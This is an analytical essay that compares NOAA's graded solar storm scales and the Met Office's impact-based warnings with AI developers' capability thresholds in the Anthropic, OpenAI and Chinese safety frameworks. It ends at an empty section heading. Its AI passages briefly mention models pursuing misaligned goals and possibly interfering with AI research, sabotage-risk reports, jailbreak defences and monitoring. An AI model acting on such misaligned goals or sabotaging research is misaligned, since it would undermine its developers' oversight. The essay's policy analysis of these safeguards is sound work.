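# Designing graded warning scales for dangerous AI capabilities: what space weather forecasting offers and where it fails

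## How solar storm warnings and AI capability thresholds work

Space weather refers to the disturbances that solar eruptions cause in Earth's magnetic field, upper atmosphere and nearby space. These disturbances can block long-distance radio, damage satellites and drive stray currents through power grids. In the United States, the Space Weather Prediction Center, part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), forecasts them and since 1999 has graded them on three numbered scales, much as meteorologists grade hurricanes. Some airlines and grid operators have procedures that start when a storm reaches a given grade.

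Developers of advanced AI systems have built something similar in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on dangerous abilities in their models, such as helping to make biological weapons or automating AI research. These frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of AI ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. Solar forecasters and AI developers both have to divide a continuous hazard into steps, decide which step a given case has reached, and attach a response to it. Solar forecasters can draw on measurements from several solar cycles, while AI developers have been doing this only since 2023 and have very little record of actual harm to check their steps against.

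### Flares, protons and plasma clouds

A solar flare is a burst of electromagnetic radiation lasting minutes to hours. Its X-rays and extreme ultraviolet light knock electrons loose in the lower ionosphere, the electrically charged part of the upper atmosphere, on the side of Earth facing the Sun. High-frequency (HF) radio, the band from 3 to 30 megahertz, normally covers long distances by bending back to the ground from the upper ionosphere. After a strong flare, the waves have to cross a lower layer that is now much denser with free electrons, where collisions drain their energy. Ships and aircraft far from land lose HF contact for about an hour in a strong event and for several hours in an extreme one. The radiation travels at the speed of light, so, as NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center's *Solar Flares (Radio Blackouts)* points out, the effect begins the moment anyone sees the flare.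 Forecasters can estimate the probability of a flare beforehand, but they cannot detect one before its radiation arrives.

The same eruption may also accelerate protons to a large fraction of the speed of light. These cross the 150 million kilometres to Earth in tens of minutes or less, and Earth's magnetic field guides them towards the poles. NOAA calls this a solar radiation storm. Fast protons penetrate deep into whatever they strike. They cause errors in satellite memory, disrupt the star-trackers that spacecraft use to determine their orientation, wear down solar panels and damage astronauts' DNA. Passengers and crew on high-altitude polar flights may also receive some of the radiation. According to NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center's *Solar Radiation Storm*, the protons also create a layer in the polar atmosphere that absorbs HF radio, which also affects airlines with polar routes.

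A coronal mass ejection (CME) is slower and far heavier, with billions of tons of plasma, an electrically charged gas, carrying an embedded magnetic field. NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center's *Coronal Mass Ejections* gives speeds from under 250 to nearly 3,000 kilometres per second, so the fastest clouds reach Earth in 15 to 18 hours and slow ones take several days. The arriving cloud disturbs Earth's magnetic field, which forecasters call a geomagnetic storm, and the changing field drives currents through long conductors on the ground. Power grids may have voltage problems and false trips of protective equipment and, at worst, damaged transformers or a blackout. Pipeline currents can reach hundreds of amps. Satellites in low orbit meet more drag, satellite navigation degrades, and auroras spread towards the equator.

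### The three scales

Bill Murtagh, the Center's program coordinator, took part in the discussions that produced the scales. He told Space.com, in *'A lot has changed'* (2024), that NOAA copied the one-to-five pattern of hurricane and tornado categories because the public already understood it. The three scales follow the order in which an eruption's effects reach Earth: R for the radio blackout that a flare causes, S for the solar radiation storm, and G for the geomagnetic storm. On each scale, a single physical measurement determines the grade.

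The G-scale uses the planetary index, Kp. Magnetometers at 13 mid-latitude observatories record how far the local magnetic field deviates from its quiet-day behaviour in each three-hour interval. Each station's reading is converted to a number from 0 to 9, and Kp is the average across stations. The S-scale counts protons with energies of at least 10 million electron volts, in proton flux units (one unit is one such proton per second, per square centimetre, per unit of solid angle). The R-scale uses a flare's peak X-ray brightness. Astronomers sort flares into classes A, B, C, M and X, each starting at ten times the brightness of the one before. Within a class, brightness scales with the number after the letter, so an M5 flare is five times as bright as an M1. Weather satellites in geostationary orbit measure both the protons and the X-rays.

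NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center's *NOAA Space Weather Scales* lists the thresholds and how often each grade occurs in a solar cycle of 11 years:

| Grade | G: Kp | G: times per cycle | S: proton flux units | S: times per cycle | R: X-ray class | R: times per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 5 | 1,700 (900 days) | 10 | 50 | M1 | 2,000 (950 days) |
| 2, moderate | 6 | 600 (360 days) | 100 | 25 | M5 | 350 (300 days) |
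| 3, strong | 7 | 200 (130 days) | 1,000 | 10 | X1 | 175 (140 days) |
| 4, severe | 8, including 9-minus | 100 (60 days) | 10,000 | 3 | X10 | 8 (8 days) |
| 5, extreme | 9 | 4 (4 days) | 100,000 | fewer than 1 | X20 | fewer than 1 |

The same grade is not equally rare on each scale. Severe geomagnetic conditions occur on about 60 days in a solar cycle, while severe radiation storms occur about three times. Barbara Poppe of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center (2000) introduced the scales in the geophysics weekly *Eos*. She explained that G grades rise by equal steps of Kp, a roughly logarithmic index, and S grades by factors of ten, while R grades follow X-ray levels that the Center had used historically. Kp stops at 9, so G5 has no upper limit. Poppe also conceded that a three-hourly index is a poor match for storms that may last a day or more. This complicates the frequency column,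 because one long storm can presumably be counted several times.

### One eruption, from watch to alert

NOAA issues three kinds of notice. A watch means that an event is possible, a warning that one is imminent or likely, and an alert that instruments have detected one. According to *Revisions to NOAA's Space Weather Scales* (Pechkis, Ross and colleagues, 2025), geomagnetic storms get all three, radiation storms get warnings and alerts, and radio blackouts get only alerts. The faster a hazard travels, the fewer kinds of notice it gets. On the five-grade geomagnetic scale, watches group the top grades as "G4 or greater" and warnings group them as "G3 or greater". Only alerts, which report storms already detected, use all five grades.

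An eruption on 18 January 2026 went through the whole sequence. A flare of class X1.9, an R3 event, peaked at 18:09 UTC, and a CME left the Sun with it. NASA CCMC's *CME Scoreboard* (2026), a NASA modelling centre's public log of CME arrival forecasts and their outcomes, records what NOAA's forecasters wrote over the following hours. They first saw the CME at about 18:30 through a coronagraph, a telescope that blocks out the Sun's disc to show the faint material around it. A second coronagraph, on the SOHO spacecraft, had begun a scheduled data gap at 18:00. At 00:30 on 19 January the forecasters were still waiting for more images, and their forecast for the next two days stayed below storm level, with a note that this might change.

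Once forecasters at NOAA's Space Weather Prediction Center had the images, they estimated the cloud's motion and used a computer model to predict that it would arrive at about 01:00 on 20 January. The Center's *G4 (Severe) Geomagnetic Storm Watch for 20 January UTC-Day* (2026) expressed "a fair measure of confidence" in the timing. Watches typically come one to three days ahead, but this one came at most about 18 hours ahead, judging by what the forecasters were writing at 00:30. The Australian Space Weather Forecasting Centre's *ASWFC GEOMAGNETIC WARNING issued 0308 UT on 19 Jan 2026* (2026) also forecast G4 conditions from the same cloud, and put its arrival at 20:00 on 19 January, give or take ten hours.

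The protons had already reached S1 at 22:55 on 18 January, and the forecast written soon afterwards was that they would stay at S1 until at least midday on the 19th. Instead they passed the S3 threshold at 10:40 and, as The Watchers' *Very rare S4* (2026) reported, the S4 threshold at 18:10. They peaked at 36,976 flux units, according to the joint NOAA and Air Force daily report reproduced in SpaceWeatherLive's *Viewing archive of Monday, 19 January 2026* (2026). NOAA had not recorded a storm of that grade since October 2003. NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center's *S4 (Severe) Solar Radiation Storm in Progress, January 19th, 2026* (2026) lists whom the Center notified: airlines, the aviation regulator, NASA, the federal emergency agency and the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid.

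The geomagnetic warning depends on spacecraft at L1, a point 1.5 million kilometres from Earth towards the Sun. A CME reaches them roughly half an hour before it reaches Earth. At 18:55 on 19 January the magnetic field there was about 6 nanotesla, and four minutes later it was 86. NOAA issued a warning of a sudden impulse, the jolt that the front of the cloud gives to Earth's field, valid from 19:20 to 20:00. The alert came after the warning. NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center's *G4 (Severe) Geomagnetic Storm Levels Reached 19 Jan, 2026* (2026) gives 19:38 as the time the storm first reached G4, 43 minutes after the shock passed L1.

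Kp peaked at 8.67, written "9-minus", which still counts as G4, so NOAA's forecasters predicted the right grade but were six hours off on the timing. Their interval-by-interval forecast, issued at 12:30 that day, gave a Kp of 3, below storm level, for the three hours in which G4 began. It put the peak on the following morning. The Australian estimate was within about an hour, though its twenty-hour window was wide enough to include NOAA's time too.

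### Why the strength is the last thing anyone learns

Coronagraph images show a cloud's size, speed and direction. NOAA's model uses these to predict when the cloud will arrive, but not how strong it will be. Pechkis and colleagues report that forecasters grade a watch using intuition and their experience of similar events.

The storm's strength depends largely on which way the magnetic field inside the cloud points, which the images cannot show. Earth's magnetic field points north where the cloud first meets it. A cloud whose field points south can link with Earth's field and transfer a lot of energy to it, whereas a cloud whose field points north mostly flows around it. Two CMEs that look alike as they leave the Sun can therefore produce very different storms. The Center's forecasters look for a long period of strong southward field when they expect a severe storm.

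Only the spacecraft at L1 measure that direction, and by the time a CME reaches them, the Center can often give just 15 to 60 minutes' notice of the shock. The first reading is also not enough, because in most CMEs the field changes direction as the cloud passes. In January the total field had jumped by 18:59, but the strongest southward reading, 49 nanotesla, came at 20:35, nearly an hour after the storm had reached G4. Protons from the eruption had also probably contaminated the solar wind data from ACE, one of the spacecraft at L1. Usable readings returned only at about 21:18, when they showed a wind of some 1,000 kilometres per second. NOAA's *SOLAR-1 Transition to Operations on June 10, 2026* (2026) announced a successor, the first American satellite dedicated to operational solar monitoring. A newer instrument upstream may well give cleaner readings, but it cannot give much more warning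 time unless it sits much closer to the Sun.

### The 2024 review, and what NOAA has done with it

When the scales were 25 years old, NOAA asked the Science and Technology Policy Institute (STPI), a federally funded research centre, to find out how people used them and what they would change. Between January and October 2024, Pechkis and colleagues gathered views for STPI from about 480 people in 172 engagements: 60 interviews, 81 replies to a public request for comment, 25 survey responses and six group meetings, four of them international. They coded 1,037 comments by theme and reported the themes that came up at least five times.

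The review is large but, as it states, not representative. The team approached people whom they or NOAA already knew, or whom other participants suggested. People in aviation, satellites, power grids and emergency management gave plenty of feedback, but the team never directly reached anyone in rail, agriculture or precision drilling. The review reports that 60 per cent of those in the interviews and group meetings used the scales, but this figure should not be applied to users in general. The review is much better evidence of how people use a warning scale, and of what complaints exist, than of how common any complaint is. Some of the suggestions conflict, with requests for both more grades and fewer.

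NOAA appears not to have revised the grades so far. In early 2025 Murtagh told Space.com, for *Space weather scales are outdated and confusing* (2025), that the Center was in the second of three phases, choosing among options, and had yet to begin the "big one", changing the products. *Revisions to NOAA's Space Weather Scales* (Balakrishnan, Pechkis and Saybolt, 2025), a summary dated August of that year, still described the revision as work in progress. The Center's page showed the same five grades per scale in July 2026. According to Newsroom America's *NOAA Warns of G3 Geomagnetic Storm as K-Index 7 Expected* (2026), NOAA warned on 10 October 2026 of a K-index of 7 or greater over the next six hours. It graded this G3 or greater, following the 1999 scale.

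### Evaluations, thresholds and safety frameworks

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would make serious harm possible or easier. Testers give the model a set of tasks, score the results and judge what the score implies about the real activity. The score depends heavily on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out the model's full ability. They may prompt the model to reason step by step before answering, or draw many answers to one question and keep the best. A low score can therefore result from inadequate testing as well as from a weak model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps a running public record of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026). In an October 2024 entry, the company acknowledged that some of the first year's evaluations had left out basic techniques of this kind, though it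 thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

Developers use capability thresholds to turn such results into decisions. One of Anthropic's thresholds, AI R&D-4, concerned the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. The worry is that a model with this ability might speed up AI development beyond the point where people can check the results, and would also be well placed to interfere with the work. Once a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals, meaning goals its developers did not intend, and explains how the company has reduced them. Other thresholds covered models that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For these, the company planned to filter what users send and what the model returns, add further monitoring behind those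 filters, and tighten control over access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". For this reason it had already promised to publish a report on sabotage risks for every future model clearly more capable than the previous one, Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Later that month it rewrote the framework, and by April the AI R&D threshold referred to AI doubling the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. In November 2026 Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from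 future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

### The two systems side by side

Neither NOAA nor Anthropic compares its system with the other's, so the comparison here is an inference from how each one works. AI capability is harder to grade than a solar storm. Anyone with the magnetometer readings can calculate Kp, and G4 means Kp 8 everywhere. No instrument can measure whether a model is "able to automate entry-level AI research", so testers have to infer it from tasks that stand in for the real work, and in February 2026 the final step was a judgement. Some solar grades also depend on judgement. The grade on an alert is a measurement, but the grade on a watch is a forecaster's opinion, and an AI developer's determination probably has more in common with the watch.

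The issuers also have different stakes in the warnings. NOAA does not cause solar storms and has no product that a G4 watch would delay. Under a safety framework, the company that built the model usually runs or commissions the tests and announces the result.

The parallel is weakest on lead time. A solar warning refers to an event whose arrival forecasters can count down in hours, whereas a capability threshold refers to a standing ability that may lead to harm next week, in three years or never, depending on who uses the model and how. The closest AI equivalent to lead time is a safety margin in the tests. Anthropic's first framework called for evaluations to flag a model while it was still well short of the danger level, with a sixfold buffer measured by how far developers had scaled the model up. The company later acknowledged that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence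 and that it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed testing. The November 2026 declaration works more like a watch than an alert because it was based on expected models.

NOAA does not prescribe responses to its warnings. Poppe wrote that the Center's job was to describe the environment, and that engineers were better placed to decide what to do about it. Users have therefore written their own rules. Airlines that spoke to Pechkis and colleagues generally consult forecasters and their own managers from G2 or S2, consider new routes and extra fuel from G3 or S3, and plan lower flights at S4 and above. One grid operator alerts its staff at G4, and at G5 may bring equipment back from maintenance and reconfigure the network to limit stray currents. An airline that finds its trigger too cautious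 can move it without changing NOAA's scale. By contrast, an AI company's safety framework puts the threshold and the response in one document, and the company can rewrite both.

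## The case for grading a quantity that can be measured

A grade can set off a prearranged action only if everyone who has to act agrees on the grade. A scale based on a measurement secures that agreement by definition. If "severe" means 10,000 proton flux units, an airline and a forecaster will agree on the grade once a satellite has measured the flux. Measurements also stay comparable for decades. The radiation storm of January 2026 peaked at about 37,000 units. SIDC (2026), the solar data centre of the Royal Observatory of Belgium, could compare it with the storms of October 2003, which reached 29,500, and with one in March 1991 that reached 43,000, the most in half a century of satellite records. Nobody could rank those storms as confidently by the harm they did, because the satellites, aircraft and power grids in their path were different each time.

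### Why space weather experts kept the physical scales

Some of the users Pechkis and colleagues consulted wanted NOAA to grade storms by their effects. Space weather experts thought this would be too difficult, because nobody has enough information about how storms affect different users in different places. Operators, especially American ones, hesitate to report faults when competitors might benefit from the information, and there is no standard way of collecting the reports. Effects also depend on how well each system is protected. US power companies have taken protective measures under a reliability standard for geomagnetic storms, so the same disturbance is less of a threat to their grid than to some others. Companies also keep installing new equipment, so NOAA would have to track changes in its customers' systems as well as solar activity.

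The review agreed with the experts that NOAA should keep grading what its instruments observe, and said it should better explain the likely effects to each sector. Participants who found the scales useful liked their simplicity and familiarity. International users in particular valued a common language, and some participants used the historical log to see how often each grade occurs. Many users wanted extra grades above G5, but the review specifies that G1 to G4 should stay as they are, so that nobody has to reclassify storms already in the log.

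The experts' objection is practical and could weaken over time. Physical scales are preferable for now largely because the data needed for a scale based on effects does not exist. If operators pooled their fault reports for a decade or two, researchers could work out which disturbances cause which failures. Pechkis and colleagues recommend collecting such data and accept that it might eventually support a scale based on effects.

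### What airlines do at each grade

Polar flights show how much a fixed grade can carry. Crews on these routes depend on HF radio, which a solar storm can silence, so one precaution is to choose a route with satellite communication. Another is to fly lower, which puts more air between the passengers and the incoming radiation but burns more fuel. The airlines and air-freight companies in the STPI review have written procedures for both, and although the details vary, the general pattern is this:

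| Grade | Usual response |
|---|---|
| G2 or S2 and above | Consult forecasters, company management and air navigation services |
| G3 or S3 and above (G2 or S2 at some companies) | Consider a route with satellite communication; add fuel for flying lower |
| S3 or below, with S4 or more forecast | Plan the normal altitude but carry the extra fuel; some companies plan no polar routes |
| S4 and S5 | Plan a lower altitude; recommend that flights already in the air descend |
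| Any R grade, if the blackout may affect the route | Consider a route with satellite communication; some companies plan no polar routes at R3 |

A dispatcher can follow these rules at three in the morning without assessing the storm, because the company decided on them beforehand, when nobody was under pressure to get a particular flight out on time.

### OpenAI's High and Critical

AI developers want the same thing from their capability thresholds, a finding that leads to a response they have already chosen. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two grades, High and Critical, after a revision that dropped the lower ones. It applies them to abilities that could lead to severe harm, by which OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An ability has to meet five criteria before the company tracks it in this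 way. One of them is that testers can measure capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". The definitions, slightly shortened, are as follows:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with equipment attached, completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a threat without human intervention |
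| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or makes a generation's worth of progress in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

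High requires security controls during development in all three areas. In biology and cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access. In cybersecurity, it further requires safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale. Critical requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. OpenAI had not yet worked out those safeguards, so the framework requires it to halt further development until it has.

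Kp uses a quiet day as its baseline, and the biological threshold uses what a novice could do in 2021. Without a fixed baseline, each new model would only have to look harmless compared with the previous one, and the capability required for each grade would rise as the technology improved.

The rest of the wording is much less like Kp, because the capabilities it grades are not quite measured quantities. The one-fifth criterion for AI self-improvement comes close to a measurement, since a company can time its own progress. "Meaningful" assistance and "reasonably hardened" targets are matters of opinion until someone sets a test and a pass mark for them. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 revision, notes that the document does not describe the tests in detail. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*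 (2026) explains that the company relied on expert assessments as well as test results when it concluded in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a forthcoming model.

### The if-then design of the AI Safety Levels

Anthropic built the first framework of this type in September 2023 with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The framework sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, and required higher levels for more capable models. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) trace the general formula to the policy writer Holden Karnofsky, who called it an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place.

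Karnofsky's main argument for the formula was that it lets people prepare for a catastrophe without agreeing on whether one is near. Someone who thinks AI will never help a terrorist build a weapon can sign up without giving anything up, because they expect the condition never to be met. Airlines are in a similar position when they write rules for S5, a grade that occurs less than once per solar cycle.

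The "if" proved hard to determine. In May 2025 Anthropic put its ASL-3 protections in place for a new model, Claude Opus 4. These included tighter security for the model's weights and stronger defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but acted as a precaution because it could not clearly rule this out. That was a sensible way to use an uncertain test, but an airline never has to decide whether it can rule out an S4 storm. The "then" has changed too, since in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

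### A proposal for China's emergency system

Zhang and colleagues want to give the if-then design a legal basis in China's Emergency Response Law, which divides the handling of any emergency into four phases. Prevention and preparedness covers work to make disasters less likely and get responders ready for them. Monitoring and early warning aims to detect a disaster as early as possible. Response and rescue aims to limit the damage, and recovery and reconstruction aims to repair it and learn from what went wrong. The government already uses this sequence for natural disasters, severe accidents and public health incidents. In February 2025, its National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. That September, a national standards committee applied the four phases to generative AI services.

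The proposal, which first circulated in 2025, places safety frameworks in the first two phases. Writing down thresholds and the matching safeguards would count as preparedness, and testing models at set intervals would count as monitoring. The proposal would work through the existing registry. A company that wants to offer a generative AI model to the Chinese public already has to submit documents on its training data and monitoring plans, and pass an assessment covering 31 risks, most of which concern issues such as content, discrimination and commercial fairness. Zhang and colleagues would add a safety framework to the documents and tests for catastrophic risks to the assessment. The framework would have to name several thresholds beyond the model's current ability. They point out that a February 2024 draft of the assessment standard already mentioned self-replicating AI, malware, and biological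 and chemical weapons.

Zhang and colleagues compare the testing to the work of the China Earthquake Administration, which monitors seismic activity to give early warnings. The comparison slightly overstates what the AI tests can do. A seismometer gives early warning by detecting an earthquake that has already started, a few seconds before the worst shaking arrives. A capability test is more like a geological survey that finds a fault under a city, which is useful but gives little indication of when an earthquake will happen. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their scheme covers only risks that people can anticipate and measure, and it depends on good tests, well-placed thresholds and companies that keep their word. Three Chinese companies promised at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and none had done so. That is a fair argument for making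 the frameworks compulsory, though a law cannot improve the tests.

### The S-scale counts the wrong protons for passengers

A precise, public measurement that has been in use for decades can still mislead the people who rely on it. The S-scale counts protons with energies from 10 million electron volts (MeV) upwards. Most of these endanger satellites, but the atmosphere stops them well above any airliner. Only much faster protons matter to passengers, because they set off cascades of secondary particles in the upper atmosphere that can reach flight altitudes. A workshop summary from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO (2026), puts the minimum energy for this at 200 MeV, while Pechkis and colleagues cite research that puts the risk to passengers and crews at 500 MeV and above. By either figure, the S-scale starts far too low for aviation. ICAO calls the satellites' 10 and 50 MeV channels "irrelevant"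 to radiation at aircraft altitudes.

NOAA's own table has encouraged the misreading by listing effects on air passengers beside the S grades. When the storm of January 2026 reached S4, the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center listed an increased risk of radiation exposure on polar flights among the potential impacts, but the flux of protons above 100 MeV stayed near background levels throughout the storm. According to SIDC, a moderately strong flare had released an exceptionally fast CME, which crossed from the Sun in about 25 hours. A CME's shock can accelerate protons to high energies while it is close to the Sun, but further out it produces only slow ones, and this shock produced them in enormous numbers. *Space weather radiation impacts and mitigation for aircraft*, by Dyer, Ryden and colleagues, proposes a separate atmospheric radiation scale for aviation, from AR1 to AR5, on which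 the January 2026 storm rates AR0 even though it was the strongest proton storm in 35 years.

Two months earlier the error had gone the other way. On 11 November 2025 an eruption sent out enough fast protons to raise radiation levels at the Earth's surface, which had not happened on a similar scale since December 2006, according to STCE, a Belgian space weather centre. Dyer and colleagues rate the event between AR2 and AR3, but only S2. The protons above 500 MeV peaked at 12:10 UTC and had died down by 19:05 (Australian Space Weather Forecasting Centre, *500Mev Proton Event End issued 2015 UT on 11 Nov 2025*, 2025). The slow protons that set the S grade eventually reached S3, but they peaked seven hours after the hazard to aircraft had passed, at 02:15 the next morning (Australian Space Weather Forecasting Centre, *10Mev Proton Event End (S1) issued 1659 UT on 13 Nov 2025*, 2025).

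The airline procedures above call for a conversation in an S2 storm and for flying lower in an S4 storm. So in November, when flying lower would have reduced the dose, they called for little more than a phone call. In January, they called for flying lower, which burns extra fuel, when there was barely any radiation to avoid.

Neither storm put passengers in serious danger. Dyer and colleagues calculated a peak dose rate in November of about 80 microsieverts an hour at 43,000 feet, which is ICAO's threshold for a severe radiation advisory, but the radiation models disagree. ICAO's summary estimates that a transatlantic flight received 1.8 times its usual dose, which would be about 0.14 millisieverts, a little more than a chest X-ray. The S-scale is also a reasonable guide to the absorption of HF radio over the poles, which slow protons cause. SIDC notes that this may have been reason enough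 to keep aircraft away in January. Flying lower doesn't improve radio contact, so the grade supported the change of route but not the change of altitude.

SIDC plotted the stronger proton events of the past few decades and found that a high count of protons above 10 MeV usually comes with a high count above 100 MeV, with January 2026 as the most obvious exception. This correlation probably helps to explain why the S-scale is still used as a guide to flight radiation, but the scale is inefficient. In the University of Surrey's *Extreme space weather could disrupt flights and expose passengers to high radiation* (2026), Clive Dyer, who is promoting a rival scale, says that low-energy protons trigger at least ten false alerts for every true one. Despite his interest in the rival scale, the physics supports his criticism.

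### Are benchmark scores the slow protons of AI?

The question matters because AI developers often measure what is convenient. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored questions or tasks, so it is cheap to run and its results are easy to compare across models. In July 2025, China's Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with "red lines" for unacceptable risk, including lowering the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents. Zhang and colleagues report that the framework pairs this red line with benchmarks such as WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology.

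Knowing the answers to such questions is surely related to helping a person make a weapon, as slow protons are related to fast ones. Most models that do better on one will presumably do better on the other, but outliers would cause trouble. A model might score very highly and add little to the danger, because a lack of facts was never what held novices back. Another might have an ordinary score but be unusually good at talking a beginner through a failed experiment. A threshold set on the benchmark would then restrict the first model and release the second, roughly the same error that the S-scale produced for the storms of January and November.

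Tests can also become too easy for the models they measure. By February 2026, when Anthropic was deciding whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate entry-level AI research, the model had scored near the top of most of the company's automated tests for that ability. Those tests no longer helped to rule out that it had reached the threshold. This problem is more like the G-scale's ceiling at Kp 9 than the S-scale's measurement of the wrong protons, because a saturated test cannot distinguish a model that has just passed it from one that is far beyond it.

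Researchers had better instruments to check the S-scale against, so they could show that it had misranked two storms. NOAA's satellites count protons at 50, 100 and 500 MeV as well as at 10, monitors on the ground record the neutrons that fast protons produce, and in November the Surrey group also had detectors on balloons and on two flights from London to New York. AI testers have far less to check a benchmark against. The closest equivalent is a human uplift study, in which people attempt a task with and without the model to show how much difference it makes. These studies are slow and expensive, and researchers don't ask the volunteers to finish making a pathogen.

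### Replacing a bad proxy

Defenders of measurement can accept all of this and still prefer a flawed number to a vague grade. People could find the S-scale's fault because the scale is tied to a particular quantity, and they can repair it for the same reason. Several repairs are already available. Participants in the STPI review suggested a grid of proton counts at 10, 50, 100 and 500 MeV. Another is the D-index, which two researchers proposed in 2014 and which runs from D0 to D8 according to the radiation dose rate at flight altitude. A third, the Surrey scale, starts at 0.8 flux units of protons above 500 MeV, and its top grade, at 240 units, matches a storm of February 1956, the strongest of its kind on record.

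A vague grade can't be checked this way. Suppose a company decides that a model gives novices some help with a chemical weapon but not "meaningful" help, and a critic disagrees. Neither can point to a measurement that would show the other to be wrong, and that may still be true a year later. This objection applies to OpenAI's current definitions at least as much as to other ways of grading. Someone who took it seriously would ask OpenAI to publish, next to the word "meaningful", the test it uses and the score at which High begins.

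A proxy can stay in use long after a replacement is available, however. The D-index is twelve years old, and the S-scale still starts at 10 MeV. Dyer and colleagues expect that fixing the problems they found in November will probably take another solar cycle. Part of the difficulty is that users have written the grades into their operating procedures, which makes the scale valuable but also hard to change. The replacements are also proxies. SIDC cites a storm in November 2000 that produced no detectable rise in radiation at the ground, despite very high counts above 100 MeV and strongly raised counts even above 700 MeV.

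AI developers can change their tests much more quickly than forecasters can change their measurements, since few outsiders have built procedures around the tests. Scores on a new test normally can't be compared with scores on the old one. But a company that has kept its old models can run the new test on all of them, whereas forecasters can't measure the storm of 1956 again with a modern satellite.

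## The case for grading expected harm

The proposed fixes for the S-scale all replace one physical measurement with another, so they do little for users who wanted NOAA to grade storms by their effects. One such user cared little about an event's size and only wanted to know whether it would force a change in operating procedures.

An international power grid organisation gave Pechkis and colleagues figures that support this view. It had recorded the largest stray current in its network during each of five geomagnetic storms. Three G3 ("strong") storms produced 12, 13 and 20 amps, a G4 ("severe") storm in March 2024 produced only 9, and the G5 ("extreme") storm of May 2024 produced 36. Even the largest of these currents was only about a third of the 100 amps that concerns the organisation. Five storms on one grid are weak evidence about grids in general, but an operator with records like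 these has little reason to act on a G grade.

People act on a warning because of what the event may do to them, so on this view a grade should combine how bad the consequences would be with how likely they are. British weather forecasters have graded warnings this way for about fifteen years, and some AI researchers want to set capability thresholds the same way.

### The Met Office matrix

The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, has issued severe weather warnings since 1988, the year after a destructive storm in southern England. At first, it based them on the weather itself. The Met Office (2026) traces the move to warnings based on impacts to a 2004 law on civil emergencies and to consultation with emergency responders and the public. Netweather, a British forecasting site, dates the change to 2011 and contrasts Britain's approach with Ireland's, where warnings still depend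 heavily on measurements such as wind speed or rainfall per hour.

A British weather warning is yellow, amber or red. Forecasters judge what the weather could do, such as cutting off power, closing roads or endangering lives, and how likely that is. They tick one box in a matrix of likelihood against impact, and the box determines the colour. If wind and rain arrive together, forecasters judge the combined effect and issue one warning for both, which would not be possible with a scale of wind speed. Each colour comes with advice. At yellow, people should read the details and take steps to limit the effects. At amber they should think about changing their plans, and at red they should protect themselves at once and avoid travelling.

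The three warning colours leave out some of the information in the matrix. The Met Office's *Weather warnings guide* explains that many yellow warnings mean moderate disruption is very likely, while others mean much worse disruption is possible but far from certain. A haulage company might ignore the first kind and make contingency plans for the second, so it has to check which box in the matrix the forecasters ticked.

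The labels on the matrix changed in October 2026. Likelihood now runs from low to very high, with a percentage for each step, and impact runs from minor to extreme. One reason for the change was that phone software had been putting British warnings in the wrong category, because it classifies them by words such as "significant" and not by colour, according to Netweather's *Warning matrix update ensures UK alerts display accurately on smartphones and apps*. The other was that British agencies had been using similar matrices in different ways. *Common Warnings Framework for flood risk in England and Wales* (Lattimore, Millard and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as "the likelihood of a certain level of impact occurring" and describes how weather, flood and environment agencies agreed on a common way to communicate it. According to the paper, Storm Bert had shown how much consistent messages matter.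 Agreeing on what a box in the matrix means took a good deal of work, even for a few public bodies in one country with no commercial reason to disagree.

Grading by impact also makes warnings harder to compare. The Met Office's *When and why do we issue warnings* acknowledges that similar weather in the same region sometimes gets a warning and sometimes doesn't. That makes sense if, say, the ground is waterlogged one time and dry the next, but it makes a list of past amber warnings a poor record of past weather. The Met Office bases its extreme heat warning on impact but defines a heatwave by a fixed, measurable threshold, which gives the media and the public a consistent term.

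### Action statements and sector charts

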